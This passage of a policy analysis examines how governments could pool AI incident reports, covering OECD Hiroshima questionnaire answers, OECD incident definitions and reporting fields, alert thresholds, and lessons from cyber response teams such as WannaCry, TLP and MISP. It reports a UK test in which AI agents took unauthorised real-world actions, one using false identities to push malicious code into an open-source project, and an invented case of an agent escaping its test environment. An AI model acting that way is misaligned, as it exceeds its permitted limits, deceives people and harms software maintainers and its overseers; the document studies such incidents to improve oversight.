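| Google | Very probably | Probably |
| Amazon, SoftBank | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Meta, xAI, Mistral | No | No |
| Any Chinese developer | No | No |

Meta's absence matters because it also declined to sign the EU Code of Practice when that came out. Mistral, the leading French developer, was at least among the more than 50 organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, that pledged in May 2026 to answer the new version of the questionnaire. Only about 20 of them had a report on the register by the end of November, while Fayston Preparatory School in Korea has reported twice.

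The number of reports has grown mainly because smaller organisations joined. Ten of the 35 reports for 2026 came from organisations in France, which held the G7 presidency that year, up from none in 2025. These organisations include the Paris transport operator RATP and a freelance marketplace. Their practices may interest other users of AI, but they are unlikely to learn of a runaway frontier model before its developer does.

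Most of the 2026 reports have a publication date of 2 October, although 16 of those cover the second quarter. The date may only be when they were uploaded to a new website. Either way, organisations report once a year, which is far too slow for alerts.

### What the answers reveal about sharing

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an analysis of the first 19 reports, concluded that incident management was becoming more transparent, with several companies publishing updates and joining schemes to share information about threats. This is weak evidence for a trend, because there were no earlier reports to compare these with and the companies were describing themselves. The same analysis found that firms selling to other businesses often gave information about their systems' limits and risks privately to clients, where neither governments nor rival developers would see it.

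The fuller study, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 submissions. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the answers varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure. Participants had asked for drop-down menus and clearer guidance.

The variation is clear in the answers OpenAI and Anthropic published on the day of the first deadline. The table summarizes each company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

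| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Do you use incident reports, including other organisations', to find risks? | Yes | Yes |
| Do you document your response to incidents? | Yes, with investigation logs, reviews of root causes and lessons for internal teams | See the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices |
| How do you share information about incidents and misuse? | Directly with customers and partners, through coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities, sometimes in public posts, and with industry groups | See the Transparency Hub |
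| Do you tell others about incidents involving advanced AI? | Yes, "when appropriate": to stakeholders, to regulators where the law requires it, and publicly if the impact is broader | See the Transparency Hub; the company has also signed an information-sharing agreement with other developers |

OpenAI's answers are more useful to a reader because they at least name the channels. Anthropic's answers depend on a website that the company can change, so the OECD's copy is not a fixed record of what Anthropic said it did in April 2025. Neither company gave a number of incidents, set a time limit for telling anyone, or named a government office it would contact about a breach.

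The agreement Anthropic mentions is between members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Google, OpenAI and Meta. Meta has never answered the OECD. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, says the agreement covers information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how members use the agreement. Because the agreement is between companies, it gives governments no right to the information.

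OpenAI's conduct in the Medicare case is a reasonable test of what such answers are worth. Its four-week delay in writing to Services Australia does not seem to contradict anything in its 2025 answers, in which it promised to share "when appropriate" and to balance openness against security and confidentiality. No Australian law obliged it to tell the agency. The pilot rules allow the OECD to remove an organisation from its public list for acting out of line with its submission, but OpenAI's promise is so loose that it is almost impossible to break.

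The institute also looked for a serious-incident reporting framework at OpenAI in November 2025, seven months after the company had described its logs and reviews to the OECD, and found no information about one. Both can be true, since a company can investigate its incidents carefully without a settled rule for reporting them to outsiders.

### The follow-up since 2023

Each G7 presidency has kept the process going, mostly by improving the questionnaire and finding more organisations to fill it in. Italy's presidency produced the request to the OECD, and the G7 leaders backed the work at their 2024 summit in Apulia. Japan has promoted the process most persistently. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, through which around fifty countries, many of them outside the G7, support the principles and the code. The group has no known role in handling incident reports. In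 February 2026 the OECD, Japan's communications ministry and other hosts, including the Indian company Infosys, held a session on the questionnaire in New Delhi.

The largest change came on 28 May 2026, when the OECD launched version 2.0 on the margins of a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris. The OECD (2026) lists four improvements: a simpler form for small firms, separate questions for developers and users of AI, the option to link to a catalogue of safety tools, and content that takes account of AI agents. The list does not include better incident reporting. The launch came six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so the designers could not have learned from it. The OECD wanted more participants, particularly small and medium-sized enterprises (OECD, 2026), but a few large developers hold most of the information that other governments lack.

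### Could the code grow into a pool?

There is a fair case for building a pool of incident reports on the existing G7 and OECD arrangements. The G7 governments have already agreed that developers should share incident information with public authorities. Several of the most important developers already report to the OECD, which has staff, a website and a mandate. The pilot rules also gave the OECD two powers that a pool would need: it could request an additional submission between yearly reports, and it could ask for supporting information that it would not publish. If the final rules keep both powers, the OECD could use them to get an account from the developer after a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

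Most published support for the framework is for its more modest benefits. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, consider it a significant advance in international AI governance and find that companies gained from documenting their practices. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications likewise emphasises benefits within participating organisations, such as better coordination. These benefits are real and may even prevent some incidents, but they do not include warnings to foreign governments.

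For that, the G7 would have to add most of the machinery of a pool:

- **A trigger.** Developers would need a definition, a threshold and a deadline. The G7 could borrow them from the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic already follow, and add near misses.
- **A confidential channel.** The present rule, which bans sensitive content and publishes the rest, suits descriptions of company policy. It would make an alert about an unfixed hole either impossible or dangerous.
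- **Duties for governments.** Each member would have to name a receiving authority and agree to pass reports on. This is the biggest gap, because the code was written for companies.
- **Analysts.** Somebody would have to compare reports and question the companies, which the OECD's staff do not do at present.

A G7 agreement on such additions would need the consent of the United States, where most of the developers in question are based. That consent seems doubtful for now, because the United States did not sign the September call for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. The other members could still pool the reports they collect under their own laws, but the Hiroshima code would then contribute little.

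Critics object that the code is voluntary. When OpenAI promised its own reporting framework in September, some safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that a voluntary scheme would not be enough. Hersey's reading of the 2025 answers gives them some support. Companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, which suggests that some of the effects credited to the code came from the law. The Californian lawsuit against OpenAI would also support the critics if its claim about undisclosed incidents proves true.

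The objection is strongest for embarrassing incidents, which a company has strong reasons to describe vaguely or leave out. It is weaker for early signs that no law yet defines as an incident. The Frontier Model Forum separates formal incident reporting from voluntary briefings, in which a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or preliminary test results. A company may be more willing to mention a failed escape attempt in an informal call than in a document that its lawyers have to approve.

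A smaller change would make the existing questionnaire more useful without turning it into a pool of incident reports. The OECD could ask each developer how many incidents and near misses it recorded in the past year, how many it reported to a public authority, and how long it took to send the first notice. Companies could publish those figures without exposing a victim or an unfixed weakness. Some would undercount, and the OECD would have to start checking, but an investigator could disprove a false number, which isn't possible with an answer such as "when appropriate".

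## A common record: definitions, thresholds and fields

Governments that want to pool incident reports need to count the same things, just as developers would for their yearly incident counts to be useful. OpenAI notified the European Commission of the Hugging Face breach, while California's emergency services office decided that the breach fell below its threshold. If each had contributed to a shared pool only what its own law treats as an incident, Europe would have sent a report about a Californian company and California would have sent nothing. Other members could not have told whether California had missed the breach, withheld it or never considered it an incident.

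### The OECD's definitions

The OECD has proposed a shared vocabulary of five terms in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which draws on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. Experts and officials deliberated over the definitions for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*.

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual-property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment |
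| Serious AI incident | The result is a death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of the same rights; or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident |
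| Serious AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

Hazards include near misses and risks that have not yet produced any event, such as a flaw in a system's design. Harm is defined broadly and includes psychological injury, damage to a company's reputation and copyright infringement during training.

The OECD's list of harms does not include unauthorised access. If an agent breaks into a database and takes nothing, the event is an OECD incident only if officials treat the break-in itself as harm to property or as a breach of a protected right. The Medicare breach is a borderline case. If governments want a pool to include such cases, they should name them explicitly.

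Perset and Aranda also let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, so the definitions do not determine the threshold for notification. The OECD largely followed the EU's wording, but the two differ on fundamental rights. The AI Act text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 counts any infringement of EU obligations that protect these rights as a serious incident, while the OECD requires a serious violation. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects one applicant could be a serious incident under the EU text but a non-serious one under the OECD's definition.

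### One British test, two classifications

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cyber-security challenge. The agents had internet access, and some of their developers' safeguards were switched off. They took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world, across 10 of 122 runs, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

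On 16 October three American agencies, including the cyber-security agency CISA, published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". The term covers significant actions that a highly capable agent takes without direction from an operator or an attacker, and that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight. An American official applying that definition would very probably log the British case as an incident. A European official applying the AI Act would not, because nobody suffered the harm that the act requires for an incident. Under the OECD's definitions, the case is a hazard.

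If both governments published yearly totals on this basis, the United States would appear to have more trouble with its agents only because it counted failed attempts. Australia may also count them. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, reports that the Australian government has accepted a review's recommendation to consider mandatory reporting that could cover improper model behaviour.

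As with a common format, governments could keep their own reporting thresholds if each report also included the OECD's term for the event. A European analyst could then exclude the hazards in American reports before counting incidents.

### Twenty-nine fields, seven mandatory

The label could go on the OECD's common reporting form for incidents, which is separate from its Hiroshima questionnaire. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) derives the form from four sources: the OECD's AI classification scheme, its product recalls portal, its AI Incidents Monitor, and the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs with the help of volunteers.

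The four sources contained 88 criteria in total. Perset and colleagues kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources, such as the country and the people affected. They added 19 for other essential details, such as who submitted the report. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory. The table fills in those seven for the British test, as an exercise.

| Mandatory field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI agents leave a cyber-security test and act against real software projects |
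| Description | In July 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project under false identities. The maintainer refused. |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter | UK AI Security Institute; government body |
| Supporting material | The institute's report of 4 August 2026 |
| Severity | Hazard |
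| Harm type | Economic or property (potential) |

Another official could reasonably fill in three of these fields differently. The institute had allowed internet access and removed safeguards, so the cause might be "human error", which on this form includes an operator's inadequate monitoring. An official who thought the malicious code could have spread widely would choose "serious hazard". The list of harm types has no "none" option, so the submitter must pick a harm that did not happen or write something under "other".

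A foreign engineer who runs similar agents would learn little from the record. The seven fields do not require the name of the model or its developer, so the engineer cannot tell whether their own agents might do the same. The record also omits the agent's exact instructions, the tools and accounts it could use, the safeguards that were off and the project it targeted. Without knowing which project was targeted, other maintainers would not know to check their own code.

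The optional fields would supply some of this, including the date, the system's name, version and developer, and the steps to reproduce the incident. None of the 29 fields is specifically for recording what an agent had permission to do. This is probably partly because the OECD assembled the form in 2024 from sources that were not designed for reports about agents.

Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more fields mandatory, and they accept that authorities may want to ask well-placed organisations about causes. Governments that pool reports on frontier models should make more fields mandatory and ask these organisations about causes. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the effects and how people contained the incident.

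Most of that information is in the developer's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level descriptions, while developers and the organisations using their systems can collect comprehensive data. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice called for developers to provide a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident. If a government that received such an analysis could pass it on, a foreign engineer would learn far more from it than from the OECD's seven fields.

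### A low threshold for learning, a high one for alerts

Governments would still have to decide when to send a record abroad. A learning exchange needs a threshold low enough to catch near misses, while an alert channel needs one high enough that the official on duty opens every message. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels and near-miss reporting.

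An example with illustrative numbers shows why one threshold cannot serve both purposes. Suppose the members of a pool file 1,000 reports a year, and 20 of them describe something that another country must act on within a day. That country's duty officer can check 100 alerts a year in time, and cannot tell which ones are urgent before checking them.

| Alert threshold | Alerts sent | Urgent events among them | False alarms | Urgent events the officer catches | Urgent events missed |
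|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 20 | 380 | 5 | 15 |
| Middle | 100 | 17 | 83 | 17 | 3 |
| High | 25 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 9 |

The low threshold triggers an alert for every urgent event but does worst, because the officer checks only a quarter of the alerts. The high threshold produces few false alarms but triggers no alert for nine urgent events. The middle threshold works best for this officer. A country with enough staff to check 400 alerts would do better with the low threshold, so the pool might attach a score to each report and let each member choose its own threshold.

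At the middle threshold, 900 reports trigger no alert. They include the three missed events and probably most of the near misses. A pool with only an alert threshold would lose them all. With a second, much lower threshold, they would go to analysts who read them over weeks. That would be too late for the three victims, but the analysts could work out why the reports of the missed events scored too low and correct the scoring.

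Developers might file embarrassing incidents in the slower system to avoid attention. The receiving authority can limit this by deciding for itself which reports to turn into alerts.

A threshold can also depend on how certain the facts are. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI promised in October to alert Singaporean agencies immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, said some governments want deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as OpenAI does.

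Governments should decide whether to send an alert by how bad the event would be if the report were true, and should mark unconfirmed facts as such. The United States and China have not said publicly what would trigger a message on their channel, so either could wait for certainty before sending one without breaking a rule.

### Duplicates, model names and severity scales

A pool will often receive several reports of one event. In the invented case of the Californian agent, the French hospital and the developer would each report the same intrusion without mentioning the other's file number. Public databases have long had this problem. An October 2024 copy of the AI Incident Database contained 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, and human editors had to link each new report to its incident (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025).

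In one example, a robot in an American warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline gave the number of workers who needed treatment, 54, and another gave the number who went to hospital, 24. Both figures can be right, but a clerk who saw only the headlines might log two accidents.

Software can help match reports to incidents. The best model that Russo and colleagues tried placed the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98% of the time. With titles alone, the figure fell to 77%, so matching may be less accurate if governments remove detail from reports before sharing them. The test used only reports whose incident was already in the database, so it did not measure whether the software could recognise a new event. Two reports in different languages, one from the victim and one from the developer, would probably be harder to match than two news articles.

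Matching also depends on the model's name, which is unreliable because a developer can update a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 in October 2025. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the company's published figures that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired answers in about 20% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm in the two months before the update, and in about 8% afterwards. A foreign regulator cannot tell from the name "GPT-5" alone which version was running.

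*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that the two public databases it examined lacked model version numbers, so they don't help identify the version involved in an incident. Unreleased models may have no public name. Developers could give every version, including internal ones, a permanent identifier and quote it in each report.

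Severity is harder to standardise. The OECD's form offers hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, in that order. The list combines whether harm occurred with how serious it was or could have been, so sorting reports by it would put a failed attack on a power grid below a minor incident in which a chatbot insulted a customer. For alerts, potential harm should count for more.

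Nuclear regulators share a seven-level scale for events, but AI has no equivalent. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) rates harm separately in ten categories, such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy. It does not treat a given level in one category as equal to the same level in another, so a pool could not use the scale to decide whether a privacy breach or a financial loss should reach the duty officer first. Mylius had a language model assign the ratings. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents received a rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off. The differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers.

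### How consistently databases classify incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is the largest test so far of the OECD definitions, although it applies them to news coverage, not official reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each day a news service groups articles into events, and language models label about 1,000 AI-related events as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and the majority label becomes the event's label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles read like hazards. The label therefore depends partly on how journalists wrote the story.

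The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Coverage of AI incidents often runs for much longer, as it did for the Medicare breach. The OECD page with this warning puts the monitor's daily output at around 10 incidents or hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another.

In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues compared the OECD's monitor with the AI Incident Database. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the database held 1,460 incidents, even though its definition includes "near harm" events that the OECD would class as hazards. The difference comes largely from how each collects cases. Volunteers submit cases to the database, and human editors review them.

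Mengesha and colleagues also searched both collections for cases in the United States in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The monitor returned 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained. The database returned 12 matches, six of them individual cases. Two of the others described whole groups of users or chatbots, which raised the estimated number of harms to between 10,014 and 110,025. A government that relied on either total without reading the entries would be badly misled.

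Specialists also disagree about what belongs in a database. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* suggests that a copyright lawsuit over OpenAI's training data may not fit the OECD's definition. Perset and Aranda, who wrote the definition, give copyright infringement during training as an example of harm that can occur before a system is widely deployed.

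Geography also skews the record. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 424 incidents from the United States in AIAAIC, another public database, nearly 47% of the total, and 53 from China. American companies and English-language news probably account for much of that gap, so the figures are poor evidence of which country has safer systems. The OECD's own study, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, tracks each theme's share of coverage, which is a more defensible use of such data.

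Reports from developers would avoid some of these faults because they would not depend on what journalists chose to cover, but the people classifying them would still disagree. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* recommends regular audits of incident databases for misclassified entries. Governments could also check for disagreement before the pool opens by giving the same twenty anonymised cases to each member's analysts. If half the analysts called the British test an incident and half called it a hazard, the members could rewrite the definition before anyone relied on it.

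## How national cyber response teams exchange incident data

Governments that want to pool AI incident reports could learn from officials who have exchanged reports on cyber incidents since the early 1990s. Most countries have a computer emergency response team, or CERT (also called a CSIRT), which handles cyber incidents for the whole country or for one sector. These teams warn each other about intrusions every day, usually without a treaty and sometimes while their governments are on bad terms. The exchanges work best as alerts, because most of the data is small and technical, such as the internet address of an infected computer, and the recipient can act on it within hours.

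### One outbreak from detection to feedback

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. On 12 May 2017 it spread between computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, without anyone having to open an attachment. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public-spending watchdog, says it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while ENISA's *WannaCry Ransomware* (2017) estimated 190,000 in over 150. Renault sent 3,500 workers home in France, and the malware attacked more than 30,000 computers in China, according to CORDIS's *Cyber attack locks up more than 200 000 computers across 150 countries* (2017).

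Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who blogged as MalwareTech, stopped the outbreak by accident and described the day in his post *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). The table combines the times he reported with those from the National Audit Office.

| Date and British time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw |
| March and April | NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sends hospitals critical alerts telling them to install it |
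| 14 April | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes code that exploits the flaw |
| 12 May, about 9 a.m. | WannaCry starts to spread |
| About 2.30 p.m. | Reports from hospitals fill the British platform for sharing cyber threats |
| Soon afterwards | Hutchins registers the domain that turns out to stop the malware |
| 4 p.m. | NHS England declares a major incident |
| After 6.23 p.m. | Researchers work out what the domain does |
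| 6.45 p.m. | NHS England takes over coordination under its emergency plans |

Detection depended on people sharing information. So many hospitals' systems had failed at once that Hutchins suspected the malware was spreading by itself. He got a sample from another researcher, ran it on an isolated machine and saw it contact a web domain that nobody had registered. He registered the domain, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year, and pointed it at a sinkhole, a server that records every computer that contacts it. WannaCry locked files only when the domain did not respond, so registering it also stopped the outbreak.

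A sinkhole produces a long list of addresses and times. Some of the addresses belong to researchers testing the malware. By mid-September NHS Digital and NHS England had found 92 more organisations whose systems had contacted the domain, and they could not rule out that some had done so as part of their own security work. An analyst removes known researchers and duplicates, looks up the country and network operator behind each address, and splits the list so that each national team receives only its own part. The sender labels each part to show who may see it, because another attacker could use a list of infected computers to find vulnerable ones.

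Hutchins passed the British data to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's national team. He also worked through the night with the FBI and the Shadowserver Foundation to get victims in other countries notified. Shadowserver is a non-profit that sends national teams free daily reports on infected computers. According to the European Commission's account in *Cybersecurity* (Council of the EU, 2017), the teams of the EU's member states exchanged information through their own network for the first time.

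Some of the early information was wrong. On the day of the outbreak, CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's institutions, published an advisory, *WannaCry Ransomware Campaign Exploiting SMB Vulnerability* (2017), that linked the outbreak to a phishing campaign. ENISA later explained that WannaCry infected computers through open network ports, with no action by the user. The error probably did little harm because the advisory also identified the right Microsoft patch. This supports the view OpenAI's Jason Kwon came to after the Medicare breach, that partial information is better than silence.

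The teams also had to explain what they were sending, because the sinkhole looked like a criminals' server. Any network that blocked it would have let WannaCry start locking files again. Hutchins credited the NCSC with helping to prevent that mistake.

The weakest step in the response to WannaCry was getting hospitals to act on warnings. National teams can tell an organisation about a problem, but they usually cannot make it fix the problem. NHS Digital had sent alerts weeks before the attack, but it had no power to compel hospitals to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Five trusts had to divert emergency patients. Some uninfected trusts shut down their email that day because central advice had not come in time, and staff used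 WhatsApp instead.

Senders of infection reports get feedback almost automatically when they use a sinkhole, a server that receives the malware's traffic, because a cleaned computer stops contacting it. The sender can see which networks have acted and write again to those that haven't. Shadowserver has done this for years with VPNFilter, malware that infects routers. It sent national teams daily infection reports from May 2018 until at least February 2022, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *News & Insights*.

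In the same account, the Commission credited an individual researcher, Marcus Hutchins, with limiting the damage. He would have noticed the outbreak later without access to the British platform. The official networks mostly helped with the clean-up, so WannaCry is modest evidence for them and stronger evidence for letting private researchers see government data.

### Labels: the Traffic Light Protocol

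Teams label their messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which a British infrastructure protection agency created in 1999. FIRST, a global association of response teams, took charge of the standard in 2015 (Help Net Security, *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*). Version 2.0 has four labels and a stricter variant of one. The table's right-hand column applies them to the invented case of the Californian agent that entered a French hospital.

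| Label | Who may see the information | What it might cover in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The hospital's weakness, while it is still open |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The agent's full log |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Addresses the agent used, so that other hospitals can search their records |
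| GREEN | The wider professional community, but not on public channels | A general account of how the agent left its test environment |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to developers on securing such tests |

For a national team, "clients" include the organisations it protects, so the French team could pass an AMBER message on to French hospitals. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires explicit permission from the source for any sharing wider than the label allows. When the source is a foreign government, this amounts to originator control, the rule that a state may pass on another state's information only with that state's consent.

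The Traffic Light Protocol is a professional convention with no legal force. Under the standard, its labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a court could order an agency to release a document labeled RED. A team that ignores a label mainly risks that others will stop sharing information with it. This seems to work well enough among people who regularly need each other's help, and a major advantage is that no parliament has to ratify the protocol. CISA adopted version 2.0 in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*.

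### Machine-readable sharing: MISP

Copying thousands of addresses out of labelled emails by hand is impractical, so many teams use MISP, a free, open-source program, to exchange incident data. MISP began in the Belgian military in about 2011, and Luxembourg's response team CIRCL now leads the project.

Each organisation can run its own MISP server. An analyst creates an "event" for an incident and adds "attributes", such as a malicious file's fingerprint or the address of a server it contacts. The analyst marks the attributes that are precise enough for automatic detection. The software can warn if an attribute is on a list of known harmless addresses, and it shows any earlier events that contain the same attribute. The analyst also chooses how widely to share the event: within one organisation, with everyone on the server, with directly connected servers, with all connected servers, or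 with a named group. The servers then copy the event automatically, and recipients can record a "sighting" if they find one of its attributes in their own systems.

FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) standard lets the designers of automated exchanges decide how to use TLP in them. Software therefore restricts the sharing of an event tagged RED only if someone has configured it to do so. An analyst who adds the tag but chooses the wrong distribution setting can leak the event to every connected server.

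Software like MISP could have shown Hugging Face and OpenAI that they were investigating the same event as soon as both entered the stolen credentials, but both would have had to be willing to do so.

### The networks that carry the data

Four arrangements cover most of the official contact between national teams. They differ a good deal in what holds them together.

| | Members | Legal basis | Evidence of use |
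|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | More than 837 teams in 115 countries, from governments, companies and universities | Private association with its own rules | Membership up from 492 teams in 2019 |
| EU CSIRTs network | National teams of EU member states, and CERT-EU | NIS2 directive, Article 15 | Responses to WannaCry and NotPetya; regular exercises |
| APCERT | About 30 teams from Asia-Pacific economies | Voluntary agreement among the teams | Yearly drill |
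| UN directory | Technical and diplomatic contacts of more than 120 states | Consensus in a UN working group; voluntary | Tests of whether contacts answer |

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) was founded in 1990 in response to a computer worm. SecurityBrief Asia reports its current membership, and Fierce Network reports the 2019 figure. Its members include Google and Samsung as well as government teams (SecurityBrief US, *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence*, 2026). Including companies matters because they see most attacks first. An equivalent for AI would need OpenAI and its rivals as members.

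The EU network has the strongest legal basis. Article 15 of NIS2, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, makes the European Commission an observer and ENISA the secretariat. Its members responded together again in June 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread less than two months after WannaCry. ENISA's *EU operational cooperation under test for the second time* (2017) describes that response as voluntary, despite the network's legal basis. After a large exercise in 2018, ENISA judged cooperation among technical staff efficient. It called for regular communication checks and more work on cooperation at the level above, where officials manage a crisis.

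A revised crisis plan, the 2025 Cyber Blueprint, makes the network the main technical channel for incident information, according to ENISA (2025). The European Union's table of crisis roles also includes cross-border cyber hubs, in which at least three national hubs exchange alerts and information about near misses. This goes further than the AI Act, which does not require developers to report near misses.

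APCERT, founded in 2003, includes the main teams of Australia, Japan and South Korea, and teams from both mainland China and Taiwan. It can include both because its members are teams from "economies" rather than states. Taiwan cannot join the UN directory, which is open only to UN member states. About two dozen teams typically take part in APCERT's yearly drill, which simulates an attack. Taking part shows that the teams can still reach each other, though a planned drill is much easier than a real attack that comes without warning at a bad time.

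UN expert groups recommended national contact points and a directory of them in 2013 and 2015, according to UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), but the UN opened the directory only in May 2024. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) reports that 92 states had named contacts by then, and UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* gives a later figure of more than 120. The directory helps governments reach each other directly about cyber incidents, so that a misunderstanding does not grow into a conflict. Some pairs of states also have their own lines, such as the cyber hotline that the United States and China agreed on in 2015.

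Contact directories go out of date when officials change jobs. UNIDIR (2023) found in a survey that some organisations that run them send "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact takes to answer a message. Most states took part in the UN directory's first ping, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*. A ping cannot show whether the person who answers knows what to do next.

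Membership figures for these networks are easy to find, but counts of the reports that pass through them are rare. The EU network must assess its progress every two years, but its report goes to a group of government representatives, according to *Article 15 CSIRTs network*. The best published figures come from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that depends on grants and donations. It served 103 national teams at the start of 2019, according to its *In the Service of National CERT's (revisited)* (2019). By 2025 it served 201 teams from 135 countries, according to its conference slides, *Collaborative response to emerging critical RCE vulnerabilities in exposed edge devices*. A single one-off report covered more than 525,000 infections with one type of malware in 226 countries and territories. Shadowserver reaches at least as many countries as the UN directory, and it sends them data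 rather than just listing contacts.

### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. FIRST is incorporated in the United States and has to follow US law, so in September, after taking legal advice, it suspended Huawei's membership. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2019), it was unclear whether the information that members share could count as a restricted export.

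Huawei lost access to FIRST's working groups and to its automated platform for sharing information on malware. FIRST said it regretted this and would work with Huawei and the Commerce Department to resolve the matter. Other Chinese companies remained members, and TechNode (2019) listed Alibaba among the notable ones.

The main consequence of the suspension was a gap in warnings about equipment that many networks around the world were using. TechNode warned that it could put a vast number of Huawei's users at risk. No attack is publicly known to have succeeded because of it, but a missed warning would be hard to prove.

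In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed companies to release some technology to Huawei without a licence for work on technical standards, according to DLA Piper's *US Department of Commerce clears Huawei to participate in international standards organizations* (2020). The change came 13 months after Huawei was added to the Entity List and did not mention incident response. A pool of AI reports based in the United States would face the same uncertainty about what it could share, because the reports could contain technical details of frontier models. Its founders could avoid some of this uncertainty by asking for a written exemption for incident data before the first report arrives.

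### China's two-day rule for software flaws

Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to report security flaws in their products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The same regulations forbid anyone from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Early reports can help a government protect its own networks sooner, but they also give it a steady supply of unpatched flaws, which are valuable to hackers.

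The Chinese government soon showed that it took early reporting seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that runs inside a huge number of other products, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry said it learned of the flaw only on 9 December, and it then suspended a cyber-security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. The engineer was right to tell the foundation, but the case may have taught other Chinese researchers to tell the ministry as well.

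Foreign distrust grew in steps. In 2022 Microsoft linked the rise in Chinese state hackers' use of unpatched flaws to the rule's first full year. This is weak evidence, because the hackers may have become more skilled. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how flaws reported to the ministry could reach China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. They did not prove that any particular reported flaw led to a particular attack.

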